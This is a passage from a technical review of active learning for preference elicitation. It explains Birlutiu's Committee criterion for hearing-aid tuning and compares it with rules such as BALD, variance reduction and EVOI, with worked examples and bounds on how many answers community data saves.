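where δ is 1 if earlier user *m* answered *q* with *c*, and 0 otherwise. The score is the number of votes for the more popular answer, and the system asks the question with the lowest score. With thirty earlier users, an even split gives a score of 15 and a unanimous answer gives 30.

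The count is misleading if some earlier users never answered the question. If only four of the thirty answered, and all four chose the same option, the score is 4, far below the 15 of an evenly split question, so the system treats missing answers as disagreement. To remedy this, Birlutiu has each earlier user's model predict the missing answer and counts the prediction as a vote, as vote entropy does.

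Counting votes also ignores how confident the members are. Four members who would choose the first option with probabilities of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 produce a tied vote, and so do four with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05. The new user's answer would reveal little about which of the four they resemble in the first case, but much more in the second.

Another difficulty is that many questions tie. With 31 earlier users and two options, the winning option gets between 16 and 31 votes, so a pool of over a hundred questions has only sixteen possible scores. On the hearing-aid data, the Vote criterion did not seem to do better than choosing questions at random.

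### The Committee criterion

The Committee criterion uses probabilities instead of votes. Write *p*ₘ for the answer probabilities predicted by the model of earlier user *m*, *p* for those predicted by the new user's current model, and *p̄* for the committee's pooled prediction. The score of a question is

$$\text{Committee}(q) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{KL}\big[\bar p \,\|\, p_m\big] \;-\; \gamma\,\text{KL}\big[\bar p \,\|\, p\big]$$

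and the system asks the question with the highest score. The first term is the average divergence between the pool and the members, so it is large when earlier users would answer differently. The second term is a penalty for questions on which the new user's model has already moved away from the pool, and the adjustable number γ sets its strength.

In both terms, the pool comes first in the KL divergence, so its probabilities weight the average of the logarithms. The scores below use the natural logarithm, so they are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Without the division by *M*, the first term would be 31 times larger for 31 earlier users, and a γ of 1 would have almost no effect.

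Suppose three earlier users would choose the first option with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their pooled prediction is 0.5. The divergence of the pool from the first user is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats. By symmetry it is also 0.51 for the third user, and zero for the second, so the average is 0.34 nats.

If all three members assign a probability of 0.9, the pooled prediction is also 0.9 and the disagreement is zero. The disagreement is also zero if all three assign 0.5, even though none of them can predict the answer. A rule based only on the pooled prediction's uncertainty would rank that question as highly as the one with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, because the pooled prediction is 0.5 in both cases. The disagreement term is higher for the one with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which divides people with different tastes.

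Anna, Ben and Chloe all like noise reduction to some degree, so a choice between two settings one unit apart produces only about 0.01 nats of disagreement among them. The system would therefore ask a different question.

The Committee criterion and vote entropy can rank questions quite differently. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan illustrate their measure, vote entropy, with a committee of four models that predict the flips of three colored coins. The table's last column shows the first term of the Committee criterion for the same four models.

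| Coin | Probability of heads in the four models | Average entropy of the predictions (bits) | Vote entropy | Average divergence from the pool (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.001 |
| Blue | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| Green | 0.48, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.093 |

Both measures correctly pass over the red coin, although its flips are almost impossible to predict. They differ on the blue coin. The models' votes on it split evenly, so vote entropy ranks it first, but their probabilities are all close together. The divergence measure rates the green coin as nearly twenty times more controversial than the blue one. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan doubted whether the divergence had any advantage over the simpler vote entropy. They wanted to put each example in the right category, so it made sense to focus on which side of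 0.5 a probability falls. The divergence seems the better choice for a system that learns a utility function, which also has to estimate how strong a preference is because that affects its predictions for other questions.

Neither term of the criterion accounts for how typical a question is, whereas McCallum and Nigam gave extra weight to representative documents. An odd pair of recordings can therefore score highly because earlier users disagreed about it, even if it provides little information about the settings the new user will hear every day.

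### Why the pool averages log-odds

The obvious way to pool predictions is to average the probabilities, which statisticians call a linear opinion pool. Birlutiu instead defines the pool as the prediction with the smallest average divergence from the members, measured in the same order as in the criterion. Heskes, in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, had shown that the solution is a normalized geometric mean, known as a logarithmic opinion pool:

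$$\bar p(c) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{m=1}^{M} p_m(c)^{1/M}, \qquad Z = \sum_c \prod_{m=1}^{M} p_m(c)^{1/M}$$

To see why, take any candidate prediction *r* and write out its average divergence from the members. The terms rearrange into

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{KL}\big[r\,\|\,p_m\big] = \text{KL}\big[r\,\|\,\bar p\big] - \ln Z$$

Only the first term on the right depends on *r*, and it is never negative. It is zero when *r* equals *p̄*, so the logarithmic pool is the best candidate, and the remaining average divergence is −ln *Z*, which is therefore the disagreement term in the Committee criterion. In the example with three members, the geometric mean of the members' probabilities is (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.356 for each of the two answers. Their sum is *Z* = 0.711, and −ln 0.711 is 0.34, as before.

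If *r* stands for the new user's true answer probabilities, the left side of the same equation is the average error from picking one earlier user at random and using that person's model for the new user. The divergence on the right is the pool's error. The pool's error is never larger than the average, and the difference between them equals the disagreement. Heskes derived this result for combining neural networks, where more disagreement among the networks means more benefit from combining them.

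The order of the distributions determines which pool minimizes the average divergence. The linear pool does so when the members come first and the pool second. Abbas (2009) uses this asymmetry in *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* to derive both pools from a single scoring rule. Birlutiu mentions that adding the divergences in both directions would remove the asymmetry, but the logarithmic pool would then no longer be the exact solution in general.

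For a choice between two options, a logarithmic pool averages the members' log-odds, ln(*p*ₘ/(1 − *p*ₘ)), where *p*ₘ now stands for the probability of choosing the first option. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these log-odds are the difference in utility between the options. If utility is a weighted sum of features, with *x*ₐ and *x*ᵦ as the two options' features, the averaging can move from the predictions to the weights:

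$$\ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\cdot(x_a - x_b) = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\Big)\cdot(x_a - x_b)$$

So the committee's pooled prediction equals that of one imaginary person whose weights are the average of the members' weights. When π is 0, that average is the mean μ of the community prior, which the EM algorithm has already computed. Birlutiu gives this convenience as the reason for preferring the logarithmic pool to the linear one. The argument also covers the kernel version of the model, whose utility is a weighted sum of similarities. The equality depends on using a single estimate of each earlier user's weights. If the system averaged each prediction over the remaining uncertainty about that user, the equality would hold only approximately.

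The two pools can differ considerably when one member is much more confident than the rest. If three members give probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.5, the linear pool is 0.66. The logarithmic pool is 0.82, because it averages log-odds of 4.6, 0 and 0. Heskes notes that a single member who gives an answer a probability of zero forces the logarithmic pool to zero, whatever the others predict. The Bradley-Terry model never produces an exact zero, and the hierarchical prior shrinks extreme weights. Even so, an earlier user with badly estimated, extreme weights would distort both the pool and the measured disagreement.

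Heskes's version also allows members to be weighted by their accuracy. The Committee criterion gives all earlier users the same weight throughout the session, so someone who would have disagreed with every answer the newcomer has given counts as much as someone who would have agreed with them all. Only the penalty adapts the criterion to the newcomer.

### What γ does

At the start of a session, the new user's model is the community prior, and its mean gives the same prediction as the pool. The penalty is then zero for every question, so the first question is the same for every new user and every value of γ. After that, the user's answers begin to change the model and, because questions share features, can also change its predictions for questions the user has not yet seen.

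Suppose the new user has answered a few questions, and four candidates remain in the pool. The scores in the table use a γ of 1.

| Question | Earlier users | Pool | Disagreement | New user's model | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.9 | 0.51 | −0.17 |
| B | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
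| D | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the system would ask question A. But the new user's earlier answers already indicate a 0.9 probability of choosing the first option, so the penalty of 0.51 exceeds the disagreement of 0.34, and question A ranks below even question D, where both options are equally likely. The system instead asks question B, where earlier users disagree less but the new user's choice is harder to predict. It does so whenever the penalty strength γ is above about 0.39. Below that, it still asks question A.

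The penalty is only a rough measure of whether the system has learned the answer. It depends on the new user's predicted probability and not on how much evidence supports that prediction, so a couple of mistaken answers can move the model's predictions away from the pool's and make the system avoid the questions that would correct them. The system can also keep asking about something it has already learned. If a new user is indifferent on question A, the model's prediction stays at 0.5 however many related answers confirm it, so the penalty stays at zero and close variants of question A remain at the top of the list. An ordinary committee redrawn from the posterior would avoid this second problem, because all its members would come to predict about 0.5 and their disagreement would disappear.

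With γ at zero, the choice of questions depends only on the earlier users' predictions, which never change during the session. The system could therefore rank the entire pool of questions before the new user arrives. The new user's answers would still update the system's estimate of their preferences, but they wouldn't affect what it asks next. Birlutiu added the penalty to make the design active, because a committee of other people used on its own produces a fixed questionnaire.

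A fixed ranking also tends to select redundant questions. It scores each question separately, so two nearly identical comparisons get nearly identical scores, and if one ranks first, the other is probably close behind. Committees of models can have the same problem. When scikit-activeml's *Query-by-Committee (QBC) with Kullback-Leibler Divergence* selects several examples at once, it also ranks them by disagreement and takes the highest scores. With γ above zero, a clear answer to the first comparison also shifts the new user's model on the second, which lowers the second comparison's score before the system reaches it.

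Birlutiu says γ accounts for how similar the people are to one another. She set it to zero for the hearing-aid data because she considered the listeners quite similar, a judgment that fits those with normal hearing better than those with impaired hearing. Each listener's questions therefore came in a fixed order, which still did considerably better than random selection. Adapting the questions to the individual cannot explain this gain. Birlutiu attributes it to the criterion avoiding pairs of recordings so alike that listeners could not hear a difference. Tastes varied more in a collection of art images that 32 people had rated as liked or disliked, so she used a γ of 1 there, which did slightly better than zero.

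Because part of the criterion is fixed, the system can compute the pool and the disagreement for every question before the session starts. After each answer, it only has to update the new user's model, predict the answers to the remaining questions and subtract the penalty. It doesn't have to draw a new committee or work out how each possible answer would change the posterior.

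## How does the committee rule compare with other rules for choosing questions?

The Committee criterion scores a question by how much earlier users' models disagree about it, minus a penalty where the new user's own model already differs from their average. Most other rules use the new user's posterior instead, so community data affects their choice only through the prior.

In the formulas below, *c* is a possible answer to question *q*, and *p*(*c*) is its probability under the new user's current model. The new user's posterior has mean *ŵ* and covariance *Ĉ*, and a subscript *c* marks what these would be after answer *c*.

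### Rules that work from the new user's posterior

Uncertainty sampling picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict:

$$\text{Uncertainty}(q) = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

With two options, uncertainty sampling picks the question with a predicted probability closest to 0.5. The rule takes little compute, but it treats a user known to be indifferent the same as one about whom nothing is known.

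Variance reduction, which statisticians call D-optimality, picks the question expected to shrink the posterior most:

$$\text{Variance}(q) = \ln\det\hat{C} - \sum_c p(c)\,\ln\det\hat{C}_c$$

The determinant of the covariance matrix measures the volume of the region where the weights plausibly lie. Birlutiu justifies the rule by splitting prediction error into noise, bias and the model's variance. Only the variance depends on the choice of questions. To compute the score directly, the system has to refit the model for every candidate question and every possible answer. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* applies the statistical theory behind this rule to questions that ask people to rank items, including those used to train reward models, which score a language model's responses.

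Expected model change measures how far an answer would move the whole posterior:

$$\text{Change}(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\text{KL}\big[N(\hat{w},\hat{C})\,\|\,N(\hat{w}_c,\hat{C}_c)\big]$$

It counts shifts in the mean as well as reductions in variance, and it needs the same refits.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, found a way around those refits for information gain. They call their rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). Information gain is the expected fall in the entropy *H* of the weights, but what an answer reveals about the weights equals what the weights would reveal about the answer. The same quantity can therefore be written in two ways:

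$$\text{BALD}(q) = H[w] - \sum_c p(c)\,H[w\mid c] = H[c] - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H[c\mid w]\big]$$

With 100 candidate questions and two possible answers to each, the first version requires 200 refits. The second version needs only the current posterior and compares the entropies of a yes-or-no answer. It takes the score from uncertainty sampling and subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the system knew the user's weights exactly.

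Under the probit model, if the difference in utility between the two options has posterior mean *u* and variance *v*, the score is approximately

$$h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{u}{\sqrt{v+1}}\right)\right) - \frac{k}{\sqrt{v+k^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{u^2}{2(v+k^2)}\right), \qquad k=\sqrt{\frac{\pi\ln 2}{2}}\approx 1.04$$

where *h* is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Suppose that for one question *u* is 0 and *v* is only 0.04, because many answers have shown that the user is indifferent. For another question, *u* is 0.5 and *v* is 1. Uncertainty sampling gives the questions 1.00 and 0.94 bits and asks the one about which there is nothing left to learn. BALD gives them 0.02 and 0.26 bits and asks the other.

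BALD is also a form of query-by-committee. If the system draws a committee from the new user's posterior, the BALD score is the average KL divergence of the members from their mean prediction, the measure McCallum and Nigam used. For three members with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is 0.25 nats, compared with 0.34 nats for the disagreement term of the Committee criterion. The two measures pool the predictions differently, but the larger difference is in which members make up the committee.

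Houlsby and colleagues compared several rules on classification data and three preference datasets, and BALD performed best overall. Uncertainty sampling did as well on many of the real datasets but poorly on an artificial one with a block of noisy examples. Committees that counted votes usually did only slightly worse than BALD, but failed on the same noisy data. The preference datasets came from regression problems, not from people's tastes, so the result may not carry over to listeners who contradict themselves.

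BALD sometimes did badly on the first few questions. Houlsby and colleagues suspect this happened because the settings that control the shape of the utility function were fixed, and they suggest choosing those first questions at random. But a few random questions are a large share of the total for a user who will answer only ten. A system with community data can learn the settings from earlier users instead. Researchers still use BALD. For example, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) evaluates it for learning moral preferences, though with simulated preferences rather than real people's.

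### Looking for the best option

These rules try to learn the whole utility function, but a hearing-aid wearer mainly needs one good setting. Expected value of information (EVOI) scores a question by how much its answer should improve the final recommendation. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, define it as

$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\max_x \mathbb{E}[U(x)\mid c] \;-\; \max_x \mathbb{E}[U(x)]$$

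Suppose tuna has a known utility of 2 for a diner, while squid is equally likely to have a utility of 0 or 3. The system would recommend tuna. A reliable answer about which of the two the diner prefers would change that recommendation half the time and raise its expected utility from 2 to 2.5, so the question's EVOI is 0.5. Asking the diner to compare egg and cucumber might also provide a full bit of information, but if neither can have a utility above 1, that question's EVOI is zero.

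Bonilla and colleagues use a variant based on expected improvement, the average amount by which an option might exceed the estimated best utility, *f*, counting any shortfall as zero. If an option's utility has posterior mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, then

$$EI = s\,\big[z\,\Phi(z) + \varphi(z)\big], \qquad z = \frac{m - f}{s}$$

where φ is the density of the standard bell curve. Their system asks the question whose answer should most increase the largest expected improvement. An option with a mediocre mean can still be worth asking about if its utility is uncertain enough.

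The difficulty is the amount of computation. For each pair of items, the system must find the best recommendation after either answer. Ten kinds of sushi give only 45 pairs, but a catalog of 1,000 items gives 499,500. Vendrov and colleagues avoid searching every pair by treating items as points in a continuous space. They improve an imaginary pair step by step, then replace it with the nearest real items.

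The better aim depends on how the system will use its estimate. EVOI suits a system that makes a single recommendation, but one that must predict many different choices needs to know about options that will never be the favorite. Birlutiu designed the Committee criterion to learn the whole function and left the search for the best option to future work.

### The Committee criterion as an approximation

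Birlutiu shows that the Committee criterion and variance reduction are close relatives when a single answer changes the posterior only slightly. To lowest order, both have the form

$$\sum_c p(c)\, g(c)^{T} Q\, g(c)$$

where *g*(*c*) is the gradient of ln *p*(*c*), which describes how the log-probability of answer *c* responds to a small change in each weight. The matrix *Q* determines how much each direction counts.

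For a pairwise comparison, let *d* be the difference in features between the two options and *p* the probability of choosing the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gradient is (1 − *p*)*d* if the user chooses the first option and −*pd* if they choose the second. Substituting these into the sum gives

$$p(1-p)\; d^{T} Q\, d$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the answer is hard to predict. If *Q* is a covariance matrix, the rest of the expression is the variance of the utility difference. A question therefore scores highly when uncertainty about the weights makes its answer hard to predict.

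In variance reduction, *Q* is the new user's covariance *Ĉ*. Whichever option the user picks, the answer adds roughly *p*(1 − *p*)*dd*ᵀ to the inverse of *Ĉ*. This divides the determinant of *Ĉ* by 1 + *p*(1 − *p*)*d*ᵀ*Ĉd*, and the logarithm of this factor is about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*ᵀ*Ĉd* when that quantity is small. Birlutiu shows that expected model change reduces to the same expression. Information gain should give nearly the same ranking, because the entropy of a Gaussian is half the log-determinant of its covariance plus a constant.

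For the Committee criterion, the derivation starts from the KL divergence between the predictions of two similar people. The divergence is zero when their weights are equal and can't be negative, so it has no first-order term. The leading term is half of *p*(1 − *p*) times the squared difference between their predicted utility gaps. Averaging this over the earlier users and subtracting the penalty gives half the quadratic form above, with

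$$Q = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(w_m-\mu)(w_m-\mu)^{T} \;-\; \gamma\,(\hat{w}-\mu)(\hat{w}-\mu)^{T}$$

The factor of one half does not affect the ranking, which leaves two differences. The Committee criterion evaluates the gradient at the community mean μ instead of the new user's mean *ŵ*, and it replaces the new user's covariance with the spread among earlier users, minus the penalty.

Before the first answer, *ŵ* equals μ and the penalty is zero. The new user's covariance is the community covariance *C*, which the system estimated largely from the spread among the earlier users. The two rules should therefore favor similar questions at the start, when a good choice matters most. They may still differ somewhat, because *C* also includes the remaining uncertainty about each earlier user. Also, to lowest order, learning about directions in which the earlier users don't differ adds nothing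 to the Committee criterion, but it does count toward variance reduction.

As answers accumulate, *Ĉ* shrinks in the directions that the questions have covered, but the spread among earlier users stays the same. Suppose the community has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on each of three independent weights, for noise reduction, treble and bass. A new user has answered twelve questions about noise reduction, six in each direction, and four about treble, all in the same direction. Each question changed one feature by one unit. The table gives the approximate scores for one more question about each feature, with γ = 1.

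| Next question | Answers so far | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Variance reduction | Committee criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise reduction | 12, evenly split | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.125 |
| Treble | 4, all one way | 1.04 | 0.56 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Bass | none | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Variance reduction ranks the bass question first and the noise-reduction question last. The Committee criterion can't distinguish between those two, even though the system has twelve answers about one and none about the other. It ranks the treble question last because the user's estimated weight for treble is more than one standard deviation from the community mean, although that estimate rests on only four answers. A variance can't be negative, but the Committee criterion's *Q* can produce negative scores for a user far from the community. For such a user, it no longer approximates variance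 reduction well.

### Agreement and running time

Birlutiu tested the approximation on data by updating the community prior with 20 randomly chosen answers from the new user, then scoring 50 random candidate questions with each rule. She compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the Committee criterion and variance reduction was about 0.95 on the hearing-aid data and 0.85 on the art ratings. Birlutiu and colleagues later reported a correlation of about 0.7 on Letor, a dataset of judgments about how relevant documents are to a search query. They had turned the judgments on 138 documents into comparisons by 50 simulated readers.

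The first two figures fit the theory. Tastes in art varied more than tastes in sound, so new users were more likely to move away from the community mean in art. The lower figure for Letor may reflect its 45 features, which make the spread among users harder to estimate. The test is fairly demanding, since 20 answers is more than many new users would give. But a high correlation over 50 questions doesn't guarantee that two rules rank the same question first, and only the top one gets asked. Uncertainty sampling ranked questions most differently from the other rules Birlutiu compared.

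She also timed the two rules on random data with 100 candidate questions, 20 earlier users and a single round of selection.

| Number of features | Variance reduction (seconds) | Committee criterion (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.014 |
| 50 | 13.5 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 37.9 | 0.009 |
| 200 | 172.7 | 0.010 |

Patients would not wait almost three minutes between questions, but they would not notice a delay of a hundredth of a second. The Committee criterion was about 200 times faster with 10 features and 17,000 times faster with 200. The time it took did not grow with the number of features, because it compares only predicted probabilities.

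This small benchmark, run in Matlab on one computer, times variance reduction in its slowest form, with a separate refit for every candidate question and answer. Birlutiu's own approximation, *p*(1 − *p*)*d*ᵀ*Ĉd*, avoids most of that computation. It needs no refits and takes about four million multiplications for 100 questions with 200 features. BALD also needs no refits. The timings show that the Committee criterion is much faster than naive variance reduction, but not that it has a practical advantage over Birlutiu's approximation or BALD, which also account for what the new user's answers have already established.

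### Rules from recommender systems

Recommender systems must also choose questions, but they ask for ratings instead of comparisons. *Active Collaborative Filtering* chooses which film to ask about by the expected value of information (EVOI) of the user's answer. Its model sorts films into types and gives each user one of a few attitudes toward each type. It learns the types and attitudes from earlier users, so a new user's rating of one film changes the predictions for many others.

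The researchers tested EVOI on 1,003 films from the EachMovie dataset, with 4,831 users for training and 1,000 for testing. Under one rival rule, the system asked about the film whose ratings varied most among existing users. EVOI improved the recommendations significantly more than this rule or random selection, especially when the system had few ratings from the user. The rival rule performed almost the same as random selection, much like the Vote criterion on the hearing-aid data. A film can divide the community without revealing much about anyone's other tastes, and a simple count of ratings can't distinguish such a film from a useful one.

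The experiment measured the gain from one question at a time, not from a sequence of questions chosen by EVOI for the same user. The questions could cover only films that the user had already rated.

With six possible ratings, an exact calculation for 1,003 films takes about six million predictions per question. Boutilier and colleagues therefore did much of the work before the user arrived, as the Committee criterion does. They calculated how far each answer could change the predicted rating of each other film, which let the system skip films that could not become the top recommendation. They also tried asking only about a representative subset of films. With 406 films, the results stayed reasonably close to those with the full set, and with 215 they were still clearly better than random.

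Jin and Si objected that earlier methods trusted a single estimate of the new user's tastes, which is likely to be wrong when the user has given only a few ratings. In their model, each person is a mixture of types with proportions θ. They choose the film *x* whose rating *r* should bring the estimated proportions closest to the true ones, averaged over the posterior for what the true ones might be:

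$$x^{*} = \arg\min_x\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\mid x,\theta}\big[\text{KL}(\theta\,\|\,\hat{\theta}_{x,r})\big]$$

where the last symbol is the estimate after the new rating. They report that methods relying on one estimated model can do even worse than random selection. They also warn against simply minimizing the entropy of the proportions, because that favors questions that push a user toward a single type when most people are a mixture.

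Their objection applies only partly to Boutilier and colleagues' model, which keeps a probability for each attitude the user might hold. It applies more directly to the penalty in the Committee criterion, which relies on a single current prediction.

Golbandi, Koren and Lempel (2011), in *Adaptive bootstrapping of recommender systems using decision trees*, prepare the whole interview in advance. Each branching point of the tree asks for an opinion on one film, and the answer determines the next question. The training procedure divides earlier users by their answers and looks for the film that leaves the smallest error when each branch's average ratings serve as predictions for its members:

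$$\text{Error}(i) = \sum_{b}\sum_{u\in b}\sum_{j}\big(r_{uj}-\bar{r}_{bj}\big)^2$$

Here *i* is the film in the question, *b* is a branch, and the difference is between user *u*'s rating of film *j* and the branch average. People who don't know the film get a separate branch, which hearing-aid comparisons don't need because the listener hears both sounds. The same team's patent, *Bootstrapping recommender system and method* (Koren, Lempel and Golbandi, 2013), covers a fixed list of questions and an adaptive interview, with the questions in both chosen to minimize prediction error.

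A tree adapts to the new user with almost no computation during the session, while the Committee criterion with γ at zero gives everyone the same list. But each answer leaves fewer earlier users on whom to base the choice of the next question. If 5,000 people split evenly three ways at every question, only about 20 are left in each branch after five questions. As in the trees for prenatal testing, one mistaken answer can also send the new user down the wrong branch.

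### Looking one step ahead

All these rules choose the next question as if it were the last, so they can miss questions that are useful only in combination. *Active Collaborative Filtering* points out that EVOI assigns no value to a pair of questions that would change the recommendation together but not separately.

Suppose the current recommendation has a utility of 2. Another setting has a utility of 0.5, plus 1 if the user likes its treble or minus 1 if they don't, and the same for its bass. All four combinations are equally likely. One favorable answer raises the setting's expected utility to 1.5, which is still below 2, so each question alone has an EVOI of zero. Two favorable answers raise it to 2.5, a gain of 0.5 over the current recommendation. That happens a quarter of the time, so asking both questions has an EVOI of 0.125. A system that stops when no single question has a positive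 EVOI would ask neither.

Information gain works better in this example because each answer provides a full bit of information about the weights, whether or not it changes the recommendation. Rules designed to learn the whole utility function are less likely to stop too early, but they may lead to questions about details that never affect the recommendation.

Planning further ahead quickly increases the computation required. With 100 candidate questions and two possible answers to each, looking one step ahead means considering 200 outcomes, two steps about 40,000, and three steps nearly eight million. Vendrov and colleagues note that the optimal strategy is the solution to a sequential decision problem, but they use one-step selection because it is simpler. Houlsby and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that one-step selection can come close to the best possible sequence.

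## How many answers does the community's data save?

Suppose earlier users fall into 32 equally common types, the system knows exactly what each type prefers, and every new user belongs to one of these types. Identifying a new user's type takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the system needs at least five answers. Five are enough if the user never makes a mistake and each question splits the remaining types in half.

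If one answer in ten is wrong, each answer carries less information. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) treats this kind of search as sending a message over an unreliable line, where the message is the user's 5-bit type and the noise is the user's mistakes. An answer that is wrong with probability *e* carries at most 1 − *h*(*e*) bits, where *h* is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. For *e* = 0.1 that is 0.53 bits, so the system needs 5/0.53, or about ten answers. If 27% of answers are wrong, as when two options differ by one unit of utility, it needs about 31.

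Without the community's data, a system might have to learn the forty unrelated signs from the earlier example, which amount to 40 bits. At 0.53 bits per answer, that takes at least 75 answers instead of ten. The saving is so large because the example assumes that the system knows the types perfectly and that nobody falls between them.

The community's data saves even more answers when one type of user is dominant. If half of all users belong to one type and the rest are spread evenly over the other 31, the entropy drops from 5 bits to 3.5, and the minimum number of answers drops from about ten to about seven.

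These minimums are optimistic. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 different patterns, or 32 for each of the 32 types. At best, the system can assign each type the 32 patterns its members are most likely to produce. These are the pattern with no mistakes (probability 0.35), the ten patterns with one mistake (0.39 together) and 21 of the 45 patterns with two mistakes (0.09 together). So after ten answers, the system names the right type at most 83% of the time. It needs at least 14 answers to be right 95% of the time.

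A system that can stop early when the answers agree may need fewer on average. For long ordered lists, *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a lower limit that works out to about nine answers here. In the other direction, Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, give a method that needs on average at most

$$\frac{H + \log_2(1/\delta) + 1}{1-h(e)}$$

answers, where *H* is the entropy of the types and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong result. Their method applies if the types can be put in order, for example from least to most noise reduction, and each answer either confirms the type in question or tells the system in which direction to look. With 32 equally common types and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 19.4.

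All these figures assume that mistakes are independent. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) explicitly assumes that when the system repeats a question, the user's chance of error doesn't depend on whether they erred before. But a listener who remembers the first answer, or mishears the same pair of sounds in the same way each time, will repeat the mistake, so asking again won't correct it.

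### Learning the community along the way

In practice, the system has to learn what the community is like from earlier users' answers. *Bounds on the Minimax Rate for Estimating a Prior* (Yang, Hanneke and Carbonell, 2015) gives the example of a speech recognizer. The first few people have to read many phrases aloud before it recognizes their speech well. After many speakers, it can first identify a new speaker's dialect and then pick phrases that distinguish the common variants within it.

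In earlier work, the same three researchers studied how many answers a community's data can save. They assumed that each user's preferences are an independent draw from one fixed but unknown distribution, that answers contain no errors, and that the available questions come from the same source for everyone. Their results depend on the VC dimension, *d*, which is the largest number of questions that users could in principle answer in every possible combination. If utility is a weighted sum of forty features, *d* is 40.

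They proved that *d* answers to random questions from each earlier user are enough to learn the distribution, given enough users. Fewer than *d* are not always enough, however many users there are. For example, suppose there are three questions and two possible communities. In the first, all eight combinations of answers are equally common. In the second, people answer yes to the third question exactly when their first two answers agree. A new user in the second community needs to answer only two questions, because the third answer follows from them. But in both communities, any two of the answers look like independent coin flips, so a system that asks each earlier user only two of the three questions can never tell the communities apart.

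If the system collects *d* extra answers from each user, the average number of questions per user approaches a level at most *d* above what a system would need if it had known the true distribution from the start. The system can reduce this excess to almost zero by collecting extra answers only from early users. If only the first 100 of 10,000 users answer 40 extra questions each, the average is 0.4 extra questions per user. The team wanted to keep this number small because people may be willing to share the answers they gave for their own benefit, but not to answer many more questions to help strangers.

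The community's data also helps a system decide when to stop asking. Suppose a listener accepts every noise-reduction setting between two limits on a scale from 0 to 1, or rejects them all. The system tries 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then the odd eighths, and so on until the listener accepts a setting. It then narrows down the two limits by repeated halving. A listener who rejects everything is the difficult case, since a narrow acceptable range could lie in any gap between the settings tried. To rule out a range wider than 0.01, the system has to try 127 settings. But if every earlier listener who accepted anything accepted a range at least 0.1 wide, it can stop after 15 rejections. For a listener who rejects everything, a method that ignores how preferences are distributed in the community provably needs a number of questions that grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.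 With that distribution, the average number grows more slowly.

The theory is much less informative about how many earlier users are enough. Yang and colleagues later proved that the error in the estimated distribution falls at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of earlier users, but the power is tiny. For *d* = 1 and a smooth distribution, it is 1/30, so halving the guaranteed error takes about a billion times as many users. For *d* = 10, it is 1/552. The true rate may be far better, since the best lower limit they proved on the error is far below this guarantee. Still, the result explains why practical systems assume a particular shape for the distribution, such as a Gaussian, and estimate only its mean and covariance. These systems need far less data but can miss patterns like the one in the three-question example.

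### Replaying recorded answers

Most of the evidence on real preferences comes from replay experiments. Researchers take a dataset of people's answers to many questions, treat one person as the new user and hide that person's answers. When the system asks a question, the researchers reveal the recorded answer. They can test several rules on the same person this way, which would be very hard to do in a live session.

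Birlutiu and colleagues replayed three datasets in this way, again leaving out one person at a time. The system could choose its questions from a fifth of the newcomer's answers, and the researchers measured how well it predicted the rest. For each hearing-aid listener, the system could choose from about 115 of the 576 comparisons.

On the hearing-aid data, the community prior correctly predicted almost 70% of a new listener's choices before the listener had answered anything, compared with 50% for guessing.

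Variance reduction then beat random questions by about as much as the Committee criterion did, and the two curves largely overlapped. Variance reduction uses each listener's answers to choose the next question, while the Committee criterion used its fixed order here. Adapting the questions to the individual therefore made no visible difference on this dataset, and a good fixed questionnaire would have saved about as many answers.

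The art data gave a weaker result. Of 190 people, the researchers kept the 32 who had rated more than 120 images. They described each image by the ten most informative of 275 features, such as color and texture. Predictions were less accurate than for sound, and choosing the questions helped much less. Birlutiu and colleagues point out that people's taste in art does not depend much on such low-level properties. If the features don't capture what people care about, a person's answer about one image reveals little about their opinion of others, however well the system chooses its questions.

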